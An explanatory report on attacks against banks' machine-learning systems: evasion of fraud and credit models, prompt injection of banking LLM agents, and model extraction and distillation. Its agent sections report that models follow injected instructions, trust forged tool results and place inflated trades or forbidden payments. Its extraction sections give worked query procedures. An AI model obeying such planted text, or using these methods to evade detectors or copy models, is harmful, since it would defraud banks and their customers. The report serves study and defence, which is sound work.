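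The choice of protocol could therefore change which model a bank picks. The filtered ranking is a poor basis for that decision because it depends heavily on how many altered records the filter removed. FraudBench did not run Square Attack with the rules built in, so its most realistic protocol has no results for boosted trees, the type of model the ECB found most often in its workshops with banks.

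Results from one query-based attack may not hold for another. On CCFD, Square Attack left XGBoost with a PR-AUC of 0.774, but HopSkipJump, which uses only the model's decisions, reduced it to 0.002. HopSkipJump searches for the nearest input that flips the decision, so some of its changes may have been larger than Square Attack allowed. HopSkipJump is also slow, and the researchers ran it on only some of the data.

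FraudBench then tested three possible defences. The table shows PR-AUC under attack. The attack used repair and mask on every dataset except CCFD, where it had no constraints.

| Data set | Neural network, no defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
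| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training, which adds altered records to the training data, did best on the three data sets with rules. It tripled the score on Lending Club. The gains on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov were smaller, at 0.041 and 0.076, with standard deviations between runs of up to 0.033 and 0.052. The researchers trained and tested with the same kind of attack at the same strength, which favours the defence.

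Clipping takes any value more than three standard deviations from the average and pulls it back to that limit. Unsurprisingly, this failed, because the attack moved each field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation and most altered values stayed well inside the limit. Clipping also lowered the scores on IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, perhaps because unusually large values are a sign of fraud.

The ensemble did well only on CCFD. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030, again about the same as a random ranking, so averaging several models gave no protection there.

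The CCFD figures are the least reliable. To save computing time, FraudBench used a tenth of each data set and tested on a fifth of that, which leaves only about ten frauds in the CCFD test set. Three runs are too few to average out the resulting noise. The attack budget is also measured as a distance rather than in money, so the results don't show whether an attack would be profitable.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

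Most outsiders would have to build their attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also works on the bank's. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) tested this by first using FGSM against a logistic regression trained on the CCFD card payments, which cut the model's recall from 0.92 to 0.56. The study then tried 36 altered frauds on a random forest, which also missed 34 of them.

That 94% comes from a small sample and from very large changes. In the study's worked example, the attack moved all 28 anonymised columns by 2.2, while the payment's amount changed by only 2.2 currency units and its time by 2.2 seconds. The data's publishers did not release the original fields that were mixed to make the anonymised columns, so nobody can check whether any real payment would produce the new values. FraudBench allowed much smaller changes to the same data and found no successful attacks on its neural network. The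 two models in *Foe for Fraud* also learned from the same data as each other, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer between them.

Carminati and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less between models in a similar test. A gradient attack fooled their neural network 99.3% of the time, but only 16.1% of the altered records fooled a random forest trained on the same data. Those attacks also altered aggregated features directly, so a criminal might not have been able to produce the records by making real bank transfers.

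Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether records altered to fool one model also fool others. They used nine models and Lending Club data, and the altered records had to obey the data's rules. They measured recall on the class that the attack tries to make the model miss. XGBoost's recall was 67.9% without an attack and 10.3% under a direct attack. Records altered to fool a neural network called VIME, without using XGBoost, reduced it to 10.2%.

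The transferred attack was more effective against the random forest than the direct one. The model's recall fell to 27.5% under direct attack and to 6.5% on the records made to attack VIME. This is probably because an attack on a neural network can use gradients to guide its search, while an attack on trees cannot. A bank that tests its tree model only with direct attacks could therefore underestimate the danger.

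Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with records made to fool XGBoost reducing VIME's recall only from 67.1% to 50.7%. Another neural network, STG, largely resisted transferred attacks. Its recall started at 66.0% and stayed at 59.8% or above against records made for any other model. How well an attack transfers therefore depends on the pair of models, and an outsider usually does not know which model the bank uses.

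The attacker also needs suitable data to build a surrogate. The study found that tabular foundation models, which are pre-trained on synthetic tables and make predictions from example rows, can serve as surrogates without further training. One of them, TabPFNv2, produced records that cut XGBoost's recall to 32.7%. This saves the attacker work, but the model still needs labelled example rows, and banks rarely release their loan records, although Lending Club's are public.

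### An attacker who learns from blocked payments

A card thief with no data could learn to evade a fraud model by seeing which payments go through. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a reward. The program sets the fields that a thief controls, such as the amount, and earns a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if the bank blocks it. Every attempt is itself a fraud, and the thief may lose a card by making it.

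Results differed sharply between detectors in a test on simulated payments, where the thief couldn't see the history of the card or the shop terminal. Against a neural network, 80% of the first 300 payments passed, and the average over 4,000 payments was 97%. Against a random forest, only 24% of the first 300 passed, leaving about 228 blocked, and the average over 4,000 was 28%. The forest missed about 18% of frauds even without an attack, so the thief gained little from learning.

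The random forest did worse on real card payments from the CCFD data. Even when the thief controlled a quarter of the features, 46% to 48% of the first 300 payments passed. The features are anonymised, however, so the researchers chose at random which ones the thief controlled.

The experiments may also make the detectors look weaker or stronger than real ones. Half of the payments in the data were fraudulent, and a bank that sees one fraud in a thousand payments would set its alert level very differently. The simulated system combined one model with a simple rule against extreme values.

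### What the attacks could cost

*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) reports that small adversarial changes to the applications scored by a credit model raised a loan portfolio's expected loss by about 5%. The calculation appears to use the model's own predicted probabilities of default, so it measures a change in the lender's estimate, not money lost. Borrowers who made themselves look safer would lower that estimate while exposing the lender to larger real losses. The study does not name its data set, which makes the figure hard to check.

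The euro totals from Carminati and colleagues are closer to what a bank would want to know. They include all the transfers that the detector passed, even money that the bank might recover after an alert on another transfer from the same account, so they probably overstate the final loss.

### From offline tests to working banks

All of these attacks took place offline. Banksealer was a real bank's system, but the researchers tested it on past transfers, not live payments. Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023), in *Designing an attack-defense game*, tried to get closer to real conditions with a competition in which participants attacked and defended models of financial transactions. The competition still does not show how often criminals attack working bank models this way, or how often they succeed.

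Outsiders would have trouble finding out how well adversarial inputs work against banks' credit and fraud models. A successful evasion looks like any other approved payment or loan. If the customer later reports the fraud, the bank knows its model missed it, but not whether the criminal had studied the model or was just lucky. Banks also have little reason to publish which frauds get past their systems, since the information would help criminals.

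Many criminals may not need such methods. Zeng and colleagues cite a Nilson Report figure of $33.41 billion for worldwide card fraud losses in 2024. Lunghi and colleagues point to earlier research suggesting that most fraudsters do not consider a cardholder's past behaviour before first using a stolen card. Carminati and colleagues simulated attackers who do use that history, but the extra work would gain a thief little against a detector as weak as Banksealer was in their tests.

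Attacking a stronger detector takes more effort and carries more risk. Carminati and colleagues doubt that their method would be easy for criminals to use, because it requires a bank's data, access to each victim's account and a willingness to risk prosecution. These obstacles matter less to an employee with access to that data, or to a group that already has malware on many customers' devices.

Other checks may also stop an altered input after the model has accepted it. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks on credit models leave out the verification steps and incentives that shape real borrower fraud. Attacks could therefore succeed less often in practice than published rates suggest, but only where the lender checks the fields the attacker altered.

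The availability of simpler fraud seems the strongest of these explanations for payments, because more elaborate attacks need data and account access that an ordinary card thief lacks. This explanation is less reassuring for loans, because an applicant who overstates their income needs no surrogate model or stolen data and may change the model's decision in the same way as a calculated attack. The lender would probably record this as ordinary application fraud, even though it meets the definition of an adversarial input.

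## Malicious text given to language models in banks

An applicant to the toy lender can type any income, but the formula always multiplies it by −0.5, and nothing they type can change the weight or the cut-off. Language models don't separate rules from entries in this way. A model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's message and any documents as one stream of text, and has to determine which parts to follow. Zeng and colleagues call this control-data confusion in their survey.

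In prompt injection, an attacker adds text that the model treats as an instruction, overriding what the bank or the user asked for. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or plant it in something the model will read later, such as an email, a web page or a file (indirect injection). The person using the model may never see planted text.

The definition of an adversarial input for tables fits this attack poorly. The malicious passage doesn't have to resemble the text it replaces or joins, so there is no distance budget. Almost any sentence is valid, so feasibility rules out very little. The limits on the attacker are which text they can write and what the model has permission to do.

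Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades an assistant to break its own rules. A user who jailbreaks an assistant wants the forbidden answer, whereas in indirect injection the user is usually a victim. The line between jailbreaking and direct injection is less clear, and many tests mix the two. In *Learning to Conceal Risk*, Cheng, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaking with 522 requests for answers that would breach financial regulations. Their best method averaged a 95% success rate across nine models.

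### Three settings in a bank

In a customer chat, an attacker can send malicious instructions directly to the assistant. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's assistant, Ryt AI, in which a guardrail screens each message, a classifier works out what the customer wants, and other agents carry it out. If an assistant can only answer general questions, a successful injection produces a wrong or embarrassing answer. If it can search all customer records, it may reveal someone else's data. If it can change contact details or reset a PIN, the attacker may be able to take over an account. Indirect injection is also possible, because some text in a customer's records comes from outsiders, such as the message attached to a transfer.

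A loan officer might ask a model to summarise an applicant's bank statements. The applicant controls the file, including any text that is invisible on the page. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, points out that the model often receives only the extracted text, without the layout that would show which parts were hidden. The model then reads text that the officer cannot see. Even if the model can only write summaries, this text could make it leave out a debt or describe irregular income as steady, and the officer might approve the loan as a result. Forging the figures on the statement is a different attack, because the model would then be accurately summarising a false document.

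An agent that can start payments may read invoices, emails and web pages, and an attacker needs to control only one of them. Malicious text there could make the agent send money to the wrong account, and the bank may not be able to recover it. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed "mandates" to show that nobody has altered a transaction since it was signed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) and *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) both note that these signatures do not protect the reasoning that produces a mandate. If injected text changes the agent's choice of payee before the signature, the mandate is still valid even though it names the wrong payee.

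### Tests on financial tasks

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 856 attacks in 31 simulated financial workflows, including loan approval and insurance claims. The simulations had working databases, so the researchers could check what a model did as well as what it wrote. Attacks succeeded 50.0% of the time against Qwen3-Max, the most vulnerable model, and 6.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, the least vulnerable. Only a quarter of the attacks were prompt injections, but these succeeded at similar rates, 51.4% and 5.6%.

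A real attacker can try more than once. The 856 attacks consisted of eight techniques, each tried on the same 107 weaknesses in the workflows. At least one technique worked on 86% of the weaknesses with Qwen3-Max and on 26% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested agents that trade shares, send emails and make payments in simulated accounts. In 200 of the tasks, an honest user made an ordinary request while a third party tried to redirect the agent. The table shows how often these indirect attacks succeeded. Each model ran inside software that connects it to its tools, such as OpenClaw, which works with models from several companies.

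| Model | In its maker's own agent software | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.9% | 34.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The researchers developed the attacks against GPT-5.1, which may have made them more effective against other GPT models. A model's ability alone did not determine how well it resisted attacks. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B completed only 12.8% of ordinary financial tasks, yet 33.6% of the indirect attacks on it succeeded.

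The most successful attacks made small changes to something the user had already requested. Inflating the size of a trade worked 40.7% of the time on average, while selling the whole portfolio and transferring the money out worked 3.2% of the time. To resist an inflated trade, an agent that is already about to place an order has to detect that one number no longer matches the request.

Where the attacker placed the text mattered even more. With GPT models in OpenAI's software, text planted in places such as emails succeeded only 1% to 4% of the time when used alone. Attacks that altered the descriptions of the agent's tools succeeded 47% to 55% of the time, because the agents treated those descriptions as authoritative. An outsider who sends an invoice cannot normally edit a tool's description, but a compromised supplier might be able to. The high rates in the table are therefore a poor estimate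 of the danger from a malicious invoice alone.

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, on 4,371 attacks that people had written for a public contest. Participants competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to persuade a simulated bank's payment agent to send money where it shouldn't. In the three set-ups that allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models sent money to unapproved recipients in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.2%.

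Most of these failures, 111 of the 140 runs, occurred because the attacker had included a forged result from the bank's recipient-checking tool and the model treated the check as already done. Seven of the 14 models made this mistake. Five models made no forbidden payments, but the contest attracted a limited group of attackers, and a better-funded group might succeed more often.

A test of banking chat agents by Pai and Xian (2026) suggests that injection may not be the main weakness in customer service. Their benchmark, *FraudBench*, is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name for tabular models. A simulated caller attempted 107 frauds against each of four models, which handled between 49.5% and 64.5% of them safely. Each model safely handled six to eight of the nine injection tasks, but only one or two of the nine tasks involving money mules, who move criminals' money through their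 own accounts. These results are preliminary, since each task ran once and a language model did the grading.

### Current models compared with older ones

Newer models have generally been harder to attack, but the improvement is uneven. In tests by Yang and colleagues, attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time against GPT-4o, from 2024, and 27.1% against the later GPT-5 Mini. Qwen3-Max did worse than GPT-4o despite being newer. Indirect attacks succeeded less often against GPT-5.4 than against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's own software, but more often in OpenClaw. Differences between companies were larger than most differences between generations.

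The low failure rate in *APort Vault* does not show that the newest models have solved the problem, because its attackers wrote to the agent directly and only a payment to a forbidden recipient counted as a failure. Chen and colleagues used an automated attacker that kept refining its attempts, and they counted many other harmful actions as failures. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025), a study of customer-service agents, notes that such differences between tests make it hard to compare results in ways useful to someone deploying a model.

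### Models that trade on news

In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report of explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) applied the idea to stock-prediction models by adding misleading tweets to their input. A later attack, Adversarial News, altered a single day's headlines with look-alike letters and hidden text. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the attack reduced annual returns by 3.67 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.70.

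Plain false news can change a model's decisions more often than injected instructions. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks, mainly with a simple agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for injected instructions. Larger models helped only partly, and false factual reports still changed GPT-4o's decision 93% of the time.

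These false reports work even if the model never treats data as instructions, because the agent's operator wants it to act on news. A filter that reads only the text also cannot reliably distinguish a false report from a genuine one written in the same way. The trading system has to check where the report came from or whether other outlets confirm it.

### Separating trusted from untrusted text

One defence is to mark outside text so that the model treats it as data, or to train the model to take instructions from one channel only. Attempts to override the bank's instructions succeeded 64.5% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 3.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the Claude models' stricter boundary between instructions and user input. But the model learns this boundary from examples and no software rule enforces it, so some attacks still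 get through. With uploaded files, the bank also has to check for hidden text before extraction, which removes the evidence that the text was hidden.

### Why a filter gives no guarantee

Many banks will want a filter to catch malicious text before it reaches the model. Yang and colleagues tested three such filters on their attacks and on 107 legitimate requests.

| Filter | Attacks detected | Legitimate requests flagged |
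|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

At these rates, if 10 of 10,000 requests were attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about six, miss four and flag nearly 3,000 honest requests. Filters trained on a bank's own traffic might do much better, but an attacker can still reword a message until it passes. Zeng and colleagues describe a way of encoding text that evaded detectors every time on two data sets but that language models could still read. A proof of safety would need a defined set of possible changes to check, and free text has no such set.

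A filter at the edge of a conversation can also miss an attack that develops over several steps. *FinHarness* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assesses each action the agent proposes in light of earlier steps, and can block it or warn the agent. This reduced the success rate of 107 *FinVault* attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 38.3% to 15.0%. Approvals of legitimate requests fell only slightly, from 41.1% to 39.3%, but even at the original rate the agent would be of little use to a bank. Two stricter systems let through fewer than 3% of attacks but approved only 8.4% of legitimate requests.

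### Limiting what the model can do

Permission limits still restrict what a model can do after a prompt injection has succeeded. A model that summarises loan documents needs no tools for sending emails or changing records. A chat assistant needs access only to the records of the customer who has logged in, and the bank's server can enforce this regardless of the model's output. The bank can also limit a payment agent to a short list of approved recipients and a maximum amount.

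*APort Vault* provides the best evidence for this approach. Uchibeke repeated the attacks after adding a fixed program that checked every requested transfer against the bank's payment rules before allowing it. The models requested payments about as often as before, but none went to a forbidden recipient in 69,297 runs. The forged tool result no longer worked because the program never read the conversation. The same check would apply if the model had a backdoor or someone had altered the software running it. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the program, but has published the data for others to check.

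That result covers only what the rules can express. The program allowed payments in 25,370 runs, all to approved recipients, but the study did not test whether the payments were legitimate. An attacker could inflate an invoice from an approved supplier without breaking the rules, as long as the total is below the limit. To catch this, the bank would have to compare the amount and payee with the user's original request.

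The user can make that comparison by confirming the payment outside the model. Saha and colleagues recommend human approval for sensitive actions such as transactions. The confirmation screen should take the payee and amount directly from the pending payment, because a manipulated model could write a reassuring but false description of it. The agent must also wait for the user's answer before acting. When Chen and colleagues had users ask for illegal trades and other misconduct, GPT-5.4 carried out at least one harmful action before refusing in 38% of the attacks counted as failed.

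These controls do little to help the loan officer, because the harm comes from a misleading summary and there is no payment to block. The officer can compare the important figures with the original pages and the credit bureau's record, but doing this for every application would use up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

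## Copying a model through its API

Every answer from a credit or fraud model reveals something about how the model works. In model extraction, an attacker collects enough of these answers to build a copy of the model, and its owner may never notice.

Extracting a model through its API requires only the access that customers already have, but it usually produces an approximation. To get the model itself, someone has to steal the file that stores its parameters, either by breaking into a computer or by finding a dishonest employee. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who extracted protected text from the company's language models without breaking its encryption or compromising a database.

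Training one model on another's outputs is also a standard technique, called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. A bank might do the same with a fraud model that is too slow to score payments as they happen. An attacker could follow the same procedure without the owner's permission.

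### Accuracy, fidelity and exact copies

The quality of a copy depends on the attacker's purpose. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) distinguishes theft from reconnaissance. In a theft, a lender might copy a vendor's credit-scoring model to stop paying for scores. The lender needs the copy to predict defaults accurately, so if the vendor's model is too harsh on self-employed applicants, the lender would prefer a copy without that mistake.

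A fraudster who wants to practise on a copy needs it to reproduce the original's mistakes too, because a payment that gets past the copy must also get past the original. This attacker wants high fidelity, meaning the copy gives the same answer as the original on as many inputs as possible. A copy that does so on every possible input is functionally equivalent to the original.

Like accuracy, fidelity can mislead when one answer is rare. A copy that never flagged a payment would agree with the earlier example's fraud model 98.9% of the time, but it would be useless to a fraudster.

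Training a surrogate on recorded answers can give high accuracy, but it won't give an exact copy of a neural network. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment that ran the same training procedure twice on the same data and produced two different networks. The differences came from random starting values, the random order of the data and small variations in how graphics chips do arithmetic. Even an attacker who knew everything about the training couldn't get an exact copy this way. That requires working out the parameters directly, which is much easier for a logistic regression than for a neural network.

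### Four queries to copy the toy lender

Suppose the toy lender's API returns the probability of default and accepts any values for the three features. The attacker queries a record of all zeros, then raises each feature to 1 in turn. The attacker converts each probability p back to z using z = ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Income | Utilisation | Late payments | Probability returned | z | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
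| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.731 | 1.0 | The constant is 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.622 | 0.5 | The income weight is −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.953 | 3.0 | The utilisation weight is 2.0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.858 | 1.8 | The late-payment weight is 0.8 |

The attacker now has the lender's whole formula. A logistic regression with d features has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough, however many loans the lender used to train it. Four ordinary-looking applications would give the same result, provided each one adds new information.

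Rounding the answers to two decimals does little to prevent copying. An attacker still recovers weights of −0.51, 1.95 and 0.82, and a constant of 0.99. For the applicant with utilisation of 0.6 and one late payment, this copy puts the approval boundary at an income of about 5.91 instead of 6. Someone who declared 5.95 would still be refused, but adding a small margin solves that, and further queries would reduce the error.

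An applicant who only wants a loan can work out what income to declare from two queries, without knowing the other weights. The API returns 0.82 for an income of 3 and 0.73 for an income of 4, which means z is about 1.5 and 1.0 respectively. Each extra unit of income lowers z by about 0.5, so the applicant needs to declare slightly more than 6.

### When the API returns only the decision

If the lender returns only "approved" or "declined", the attacker can look for the income at which the answer changes. Searching incomes from 0 to 16,000 a month to the nearest 10 takes 11 queries, because each answer halves the remaining range. With no late payments and utilisation of 0, the boundary is at an income of 2. It moves to 6 when utilisation is 1, and to 3.6 when there is one late payment and utilisation is 0. The attacker can then write the lender's rule as:

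decline if income ≤ 2 + 4 × utilisation + 1.6 × late payments

This is the original formula divided by 0.5. It gives the same decision for every applicant but cannot reproduce the probabilities, because multiplying all four parameters by any positive number leaves the decisions unchanged. The attack takes 33 queries instead of 4 because a yes-or-no answer contains less information than a score with about a hundred possible values.

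### Attacks on commercial prediction services

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is the founding study of model extraction. The researchers attacked BigML and Amazon, two online services that trained models for customers and used those models to answer queries. They trained the target models in their own accounts, so the study shows that the services were vulnerable but not that anyone had stolen a customer's model.

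One target was a decision tree trained on German Credit, a public data set of 1,000 loan applicants. A tree has no formula to solve, so the attack looked for its cut-offs:

1. Send a record and note the answer and its confidence score, which together usually identify the leaf that the record reached.
2. Change one field at a time, and search for the values at which the answer or score changes. These are the cut-offs on the path to that leaf.
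3. Treat each new combination of answer and score as an unexplored leaf, and repeat until there are no more.

This method copied all 26 leaves of the BigML tree in 1,722 queries. BigML also accepted incomplete records, which let the researchers explore the tree from the top down. This faster version needed 1,150 queries and took under 11 minutes.

Amazon's service divided each numeric field into ranges, then used logistic regression with a separate weight for each range. To copy a model that predicted people's income, Tramèr and colleagues had to find the edges of those ranges before solving for the weights. The attack took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested.

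Neural networks took more queries to copy. A small one with 2,225 parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy gave the same answer as the original on 99.96% of test records. When the researchers used only the predicted classes, without confidence scores, their copies still matched several types of model on over 99% of possible inputs. But attacks on neural networks and on regressions with more than two classes needed up to 100 times as many queries.

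The German Credit result does not carry over directly to the boosted models that many banks use. A new score from a single tree indicates a new leaf, but a new score from a boosted model shows only that the record crossed a cut-off in at least one of the many trees, without revealing which.

### Recent attacks on tabular models

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general attack that trains a surrogate on up to 1,000 queries. The attack starts with a handful of real records and mixes their values to make new ones. It then takes pairs of records that the target classifies differently and searches between them for the point where the classification changes. Finally, it moves individual fields to either side of the quartiles in the attacker's own data. The table compares its fidelity with that of a basic attack that changes randomly chosen fields by fixed steps.

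| Target model | Crop data, basic | Crop data, CUTPURSE | Digit data, basic | Digit data, CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 38.9% | 91.6% | 57.2% | 86.1% |
| Random forest | 64.3% | 91.3% | 47.6% | 73.4% |
| Decision tree | 40.0% | 89.9% | 30.7% | 49.6% |

Where an attacker places the queries matters a great deal. But even the better attack did poorly on the decision tree trained on the digit data, although Tramèr and colleagues had copied trees exactly. CUTPURSE works on more types of model because it doesn't use scores to identify leaves, but those scores are what make a single tree easy to copy.

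The percentages are also a poor guide to fidelity on a credit model, because the crop data have 17 possible answers and the digit data have 10, whereas a loan application has two or three. The study did not test boosted trees. It assumed that the attacker sees probabilities, knows the type of model and has some realistic records. On two data sets with only categorical fields, the mixing and boundary search lowered fidelity by 1.7 percentage points on average, which may matter for loan forms with many such fields.

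Services that explain their decisions can be easier to copy. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) proved that an attacker can use counterfactual explanations to make exact copies of tree models, including boosted ones.

### A vendor's API and a lender's application form

A vendor's scoring API operates under conditions close to those in these studies. The client is another firm, which may send thousands of records a day and needs a precise score for each. If the client supplies every field, it can submit any values. It may not need made-up values, because its real applications already produce pairs of inputs and scores. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions with only 41 queries on average.

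Suppose a vendor charges $0.50 per score and a lender assesses 2,000 applicants a month, so the lender pays $1,000 a month. If the vendor's model were as simple as the German Credit tree, copying it would take 1,150 queries and cost $575, less than one month's fees. A new lender has the most to gain, because it would otherwise have to wait years to see which of its own borrowers repay.

Several things reduce the benefit to a client of copying a vendor's model. The copy becomes outdated when the vendor retrains its model. The client has signed a contract and would risk a lawsuit. If the vendor adds credit-bureau data or its own records to each query, the client may not see the values the model uses, and would still have to buy that data to run a copy.

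A lender's model is much harder to copy when the lender answers one identified applicant at a time. Applicants usually see only a decision. The better attacks rely on sending records halfway between two real ones or varying one field across its whole range, which nobody can do with a real person's credit history. Even 1,150 applications would need hundreds of cooperating applicants. A broker has access to applicants but can't choose their credit histories. An online eligibility checker that gives instant answers without verifying anything would remove much of this protection.

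An outsider is therefore unlikely to copy a lender's whole model through its application form. Few of these obstacles apply to an employee or contractor who can query the internal API, or to someone who has stolen a client firm's login. An applicant or broker may also need only a small part of the model, such as how income affects the result for people with one late payment.

The public evidence of model copying comes from outside banks. Tramèr and colleagues copied their own models, Magara and colleagues used public data, and the large campaigns that AI companies reported in 2026 targeted language models. *The API Threat Landscape*, a 2025 guide from FS-ISAC, the financial industry's body for sharing threat information, covers exposed passwords, undocumented APIs and weak authorisation, but does not mention model copying. Someone may still have copied a bank's model, because a client that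 did so would have sent ordinary queries and paid for them, leaving the vendor with little to investigate.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Copying a language model takes far more queries. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. The companies wanted their own models to be better at coding, reasoning and using tools, so they sought accuracy rather than an exact copy.

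Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The campaigns then grew. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes attacks by seven Chinese companies. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* discusses an earlier accusation, which put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million between 22 April and 5 June. The two periods overlap, so the figures cannot be added together.

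All these numbers come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to each company. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the campaigns to argue for limits on chip exports to China. But three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made similar accusations in a joint advisory in September, which names six companies, five of them also on Anthropic's list.

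The dispute has become political. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China warned of "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain its AI models. In November, OpenAI called on Congress to legislate and strengthen export controls, according to *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

### What the campaigns mean for a bank

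A bank that runs its own customer assistant is a less attractive target than Anthropic or OpenAI. The attackers wanted general abilities such as coding, which they can get directly from the strongest models. A competitor might want to imitate a bank's assistant, but the assistant's answers about fees and lost cards are probably not worth creating thousands of fake accounts to collect.

Stolen access is a more immediate concern. Anthropic reports that resellers often use API credentials taken from legitimate companies. If a bank leaks the credentials for the model behind its assistant, others could use the bank's account to distill the model, at the bank's expense and under its name.

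Confidential data can also end up in someone else's training set. Anthropic found that some resellers save users' conversations and sell them to AI companies. It also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had sent some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. These requests included internal company documents and working passwords. A bank that reaches a model through an intermediary therefore needs to know which company processes its requests and who keeps the records.

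Anthropic could look for tens of thousands of similar prompts arriving from hundreds of accounts, but a scoring vendor cannot rely on volume to detect an attacker. The 1,150 queries that copied the German Credit tree would fit into one day's normal traffic from a single client.

### Rate limits and coarser answers

RAND's *Model Extraction* rates these attacks as relatively easy when there are no access controls or query limits. FS-ISAC recommends rate limits and quotas for bank APIs mainly to protect the systems behind them, but these limits also slow copying. At 100 queries a day, copying the German Credit tree would take 12 days and copying the small neural network about 111. A vendor can't set such a low limit for a client with 2,000 applicants a day.

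Query limits work better when the API also returns less detailed answers. Tramèr and colleagues found that removing the scores made models up to 100 times harder to copy. If that upper figure applied to the neural network, copying it would take about 30 years instead of 111 days. A lender loses little by returning only decisions to applicants, but a vendor's clients need scores to set interest rates and choose their own cut-offs, so a vendor is less able to withhold them.

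Coarser answers can also make a decision tree harder to explore, because different leaves may then return the same output. One of the trees that Tramèr and colleagues attacked had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of answer and score. Their basic method produced a copy that matched the original on 92% of test records. When they could also send incomplete records, they copied the tree perfectly in 4,013 queries. Rejecting incomplete records would block this method but also turn away honest clients whose applicants have gaps in their files.

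Language-model companies can withhold part of a model's output without spoiling the product. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text is especially useful for training another model, so Anthropic shows users a summary instead. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a coding benchmark, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. The summaries clearly remain useful to a copier. A credit score comes with no written reasoning to withhold, so a scoring vendor can only make the score itself less precise.

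Hiding a model's reasoning also has a drawback for honest users. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argues that the reasoning often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. Losing that warning would matter to a bank whose agent can start payments.

### Monitoring and account checks

A monitor can look for sequences of queries that honest clients would not send. The search for the toy lender's income boundary is easy to spot because it sends 11 nearly identical applications that close in on one number. Magara and colleagues cite an earlier system, PRADA, that looks for unusual distributions of queries to neural networks. An attacker can respond by mixing the queries with real applications or spreading them over several weeks. When the API returns precise scores from a logistic regression, there may be no unusual pattern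 to detect, because ordinary applications are enough to copy the model.

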